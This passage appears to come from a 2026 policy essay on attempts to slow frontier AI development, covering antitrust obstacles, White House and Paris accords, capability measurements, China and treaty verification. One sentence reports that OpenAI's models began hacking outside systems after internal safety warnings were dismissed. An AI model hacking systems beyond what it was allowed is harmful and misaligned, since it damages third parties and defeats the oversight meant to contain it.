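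Six days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the consumers built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

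The suit may well fail, because US courts require evidence of an actual agreement, and companies can say or do similar things without making one. But plaintiffs who win such a case can collect three times their losses, so even a weak suit penalizes cooperation by giving company lawyers a reason to advise against further talks.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to a joint slowdown because it most discourages the kind of talk that works best in experiments, free conversation among competitors. AI companies can share research on making models safer with little legal risk. But a joint slowdown requires an agreement to limit the pace of development, which is much closer to what the law forbids.

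The Trump administration rejected an antitrust exemption. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse and proposes another way to structure safety talks. Constantin notes that the European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004, so companies cannot request one there, and that its only special allowance for standards agreed among competitors covers sustainability.

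The sceptics have a point, because companies that meet to discuss the pace of AI development could easily end up discussing prices. Having a government official attend and publishing a record of each meeting would reduce that risk. A legal limit on the pace of development would avoid the problem altogether, because the companies wouldn't need an agreement with each other.

### What the White House offered instead

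President Trump rejected pacing almost at once, calling its premise a "sick conspiracy" and saying on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Grech, *Dario Is Right*, 2026). He also said that slowing down would give China an advantage. These remarks changed no rule, but they made the government less likely to force a reluctant company to keep to an agreed pace. By 17 September, according to Grech, neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the position they had endorsed five days earlier.

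On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump called "morally binding". The one-page document provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The accord therefore sets safeguards but does nothing to slow development. Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

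Moral commitments can change behaviour, as promises did in the Amsterdam experiment by He and colleagues, where people promised a particular partner, face to face, to make a particular choice. The companies, however, signed a general document in front of the president, and no rival could say exactly what would break it.

The same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, an example of how badly self-policing can go.

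The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is even looser. The signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could help rivals learn about each other's failures, but would reveal little about how fast each is moving. If one company that refuses to stop can win the whole race, an agreement without Google, Meta or anyone in China can do little to prevent that.

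On 3 December the White House published dates for carrying out its own accord. By 31 December each of the six companies is to form a team to monitor its models' safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review them. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

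Because this promise has dates, it is easier to check than the September accord. By New Year's Day anyone will be able to ask whether each company has hired an auditor. How much the auditors help will depend on who reads their findings. If they report only to the company that pays them, its rivals will learn nothing, and the companies will have as much reason as before to suspect each other of racing.

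### Whether development slowed

Nothing measured by November suggests that these attempts slowed AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new leading models that month, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test on which the best models had scored under 1% in March, the new models scored 79% and 70% respectively with the standard setup, according to the test's makers and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

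METR, a research group that evaluates AI, tracks the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks would take a skilled person. In June, Anthropic wrote that this length was doubling roughly every four months. On 20 November, METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The length would grow about eightfold in a year at the June rate and about tenfold at the November rate.

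These figures rule out a dramatic slowdown over the year as a whole, but they are weak evidence about what happened after Amodei's essay. Only 69 days passed between the essay and METR's report. In that time, task length would have grown by about 55% at a doubling time of 3.6 months, or by about 24% if every company had halved its pace on the day of the essay. METR's measurements are much too rough to distinguish the two. In 2025, its estimate for GPT-5 alone ranged from about one hour to four and a half. The companies had also probably done much of the work on the November models before September.

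A more basic problem is that nobody has said what pacing would look like in the data. Amodei wrote that pacing doesn't mean halting training and that "Progress will still seem fast", a description that almost any result would fit. Such a vague aim is probably also hard to keep to, as Martínez-Martínez and Normann's results on partial cooperation suggest. An agreement that set a number, such as a maximum yearly increase in computing power, would be easier to check, even if the number were crude.

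The clearest delays of 2026 came from a government order and an accident. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and US officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Nolan describes. OpenAI also paused its own training after the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios. The suspensions kept customers waiting but didn't necessarily slow research inside the companies. They do show that the US government can stop a release quickly, even without a new law.

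### Who would gain from slowing down

The argument for voluntary steps is that they change what companies stand to gain. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top" in which some people join Anthropic because of a safety practice it has adopted, Anthropic asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies become more interested in the practice. If this effect is strong, a company that holds back loses less overall, because gaining staff and customers partly makes up for losing speed. This is the only plausible change in payoffs from any of the year's initiatives, and the evidence for it is mostly Amodei's own account.

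OpenAI's quick promise to match Anthropic in admitting evaluators fits his account. But admitting a few evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up the lead, so the promise may be no better a guide to behaviour at high stakes than the low-stakes cooperation in Yamagishi's Tokyo experiments.

Supporters of binding law think the year's events show that voluntary steps aren't enough. US Congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the July statement, which by then had more than 1,300 signatures, and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (Gottheimer, *STATEMENT*, 2026). The sponsors of three state AI safety laws called the summer's incidents a warning shot (New York State Assembly, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). By November Amodei was also asking for a law. His outline has five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits,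 evaluators inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

The evidence from experiments suggests that the supporters of law have the better argument about American companies. A law would bind companies that have not signed an agreement, and it could punish a company that sped up, so its rivals would not have to retaliate by racing. It would not directly restrain companies abroad. It might also be slow to pass, and Trump opposes the whole idea.

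Other critics think the leading companies are protecting themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it, and asks why the industry should regulate itself. Sacks has mocked Amodei's proposals as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replies that many industries thrive under safety regulation. Critics also noticed that, days before its June call, Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, told Scientific American that he didn't think the call was genuine.

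Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer who signed the July statement, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if people really believed things were this serious.

It is hard to tell from companies' proposals whether they are sincere, because a leader has selfish as well as unselfish reasons to want a slowdown, as in the moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues. The critics' theory predicts that companies that are behind will object. Musk agreed with Amodei, although his company xAI is usually thought to be behind Anthropic and OpenAI. This is only slight evidence against the theory, because Musk did not have to give up anything to express agreement in three words. A company would give stronger evidence of sincerity if it delayed an important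 model while its rivals could see that the model was ready.

The companies' motives matter less if outsiders can check what they do, because a selfish company that slows down under inspection is as slow as a sincere one. Motives matter more later, when the companies must answer to shareholders who may want them to compete. Anthropic's prospectus reportedly describes a path to a value of over $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he sees the same conflict.

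### China

In the United States, the most common objection to slowing down is that China would take the lead. Amodei partly agrees. He wants any pacing to preserve the American lead, and he supports limits on exports to China. In November he wrote that pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first. Anthropic had published a more favorable view of pausing in June.

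If the United States slows down alone, it can gain no more time than the length of its lead without being overtaken. Suppose American companies are a year away from a dangerous level of AI at full speed, and Chinese companies are six months behind them. The Chinese, still at full speed, will get there in 18 months, so the Americans can delay by at most six months without coming second. Amodei's extra year or two would therefore need either a lead that long or China's cooperation.

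This simple calculation assumes that Chinese companies would keep advancing at the same speed. To the extent that they advance by learning from American models, they would slow down too, and the United States could gain more time.

It also assumes that coming second would be a disaster. Bauschard (2026) doubts this in *The Race to What?*. He asks which abilities the lead covers, how large it is, how long it would last, and why a somewhat better model should outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. He also asks why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make all three irrelevant. Katzke and Futerman make a similar point about the dangers of winning.

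The Chinese government has not proposed a slowdown. Its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 calls for international work on testing and assessing risks, but also for faster construction of data centres and wider use of AI. In *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai pointed out how close Anthropic's June call was to the company's share filing. So at least some Chinese readers shared the American critics' suspicion of Anthropic's motives. This makes it harder to persuade China that AI is dangerous, because the most prominent warnings come from the American companies it is trying to catch up with.

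The American and Chinese governments talk about some AI risks. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, rather than AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the month of a Chinese state visit to Washington, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline can keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, much as messages helped players explain accidental defections in the high-return game run by Arechar and colleagues. But it doesn't commit either country to a particular pace of AI development.

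China's leaders might also see an agreement on pace as unfair. Amodei's plan would have China accept a slower race while it was behind and while the United States limited its access to advanced chips. If China's leaders dislike unfair offers as much as the elites whom LeVeck and colleagues studied, they will want something in return for staying behind, such as access to chips or a share in the benefits of the most advanced AI. American politicians would find either hard to offer.

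### Two treaties

Anthropic names the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as an example of successful verification. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each country's inspectors could visit the other's bases at short notice, and some lived beside a missile factory in the other country to check what left it. Amodei's evaluators would do a similar job inside AI companies.

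The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union helped write it, signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at supposedly civilian research institutes. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but some Soviet officials assumed it was cheating as well. Russia admitted the programme only in 1992.

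Inspection was an important difference between the two treaties, but missiles were also easier to inspect, because they are large and have no civilian use, and each side could count the other's. Laboratories that grow bacteria for weapons look much like those that make vaccines. The payoffs differed too. If the Soviet Union had kept its missiles, the United States would have kept its own in Europe, within minutes of Soviet targets. A country that broke the convention faced no such response, because the United States had disarmed without waiting for anyone else.

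Like missiles, the largest data centres are visible from space, but the work inside them, like work with germs, can be civilian, military or both. Inspectors would have to see what the computers are doing, and evaluators with employee-like access could report roughly that. No country has yet offered such access to a foreign rival.

Even the missile treaty didn't last. Its inspection rights expired in 2001, as planned. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and in 2019 the United States withdrew. The only real penalty for cheating was that the other side could start building missiles again. That threat works if rebuilding takes about as long as cheating does. It would work much less well in AI if a few months of secret progress gave one side a lead the other could never make up.
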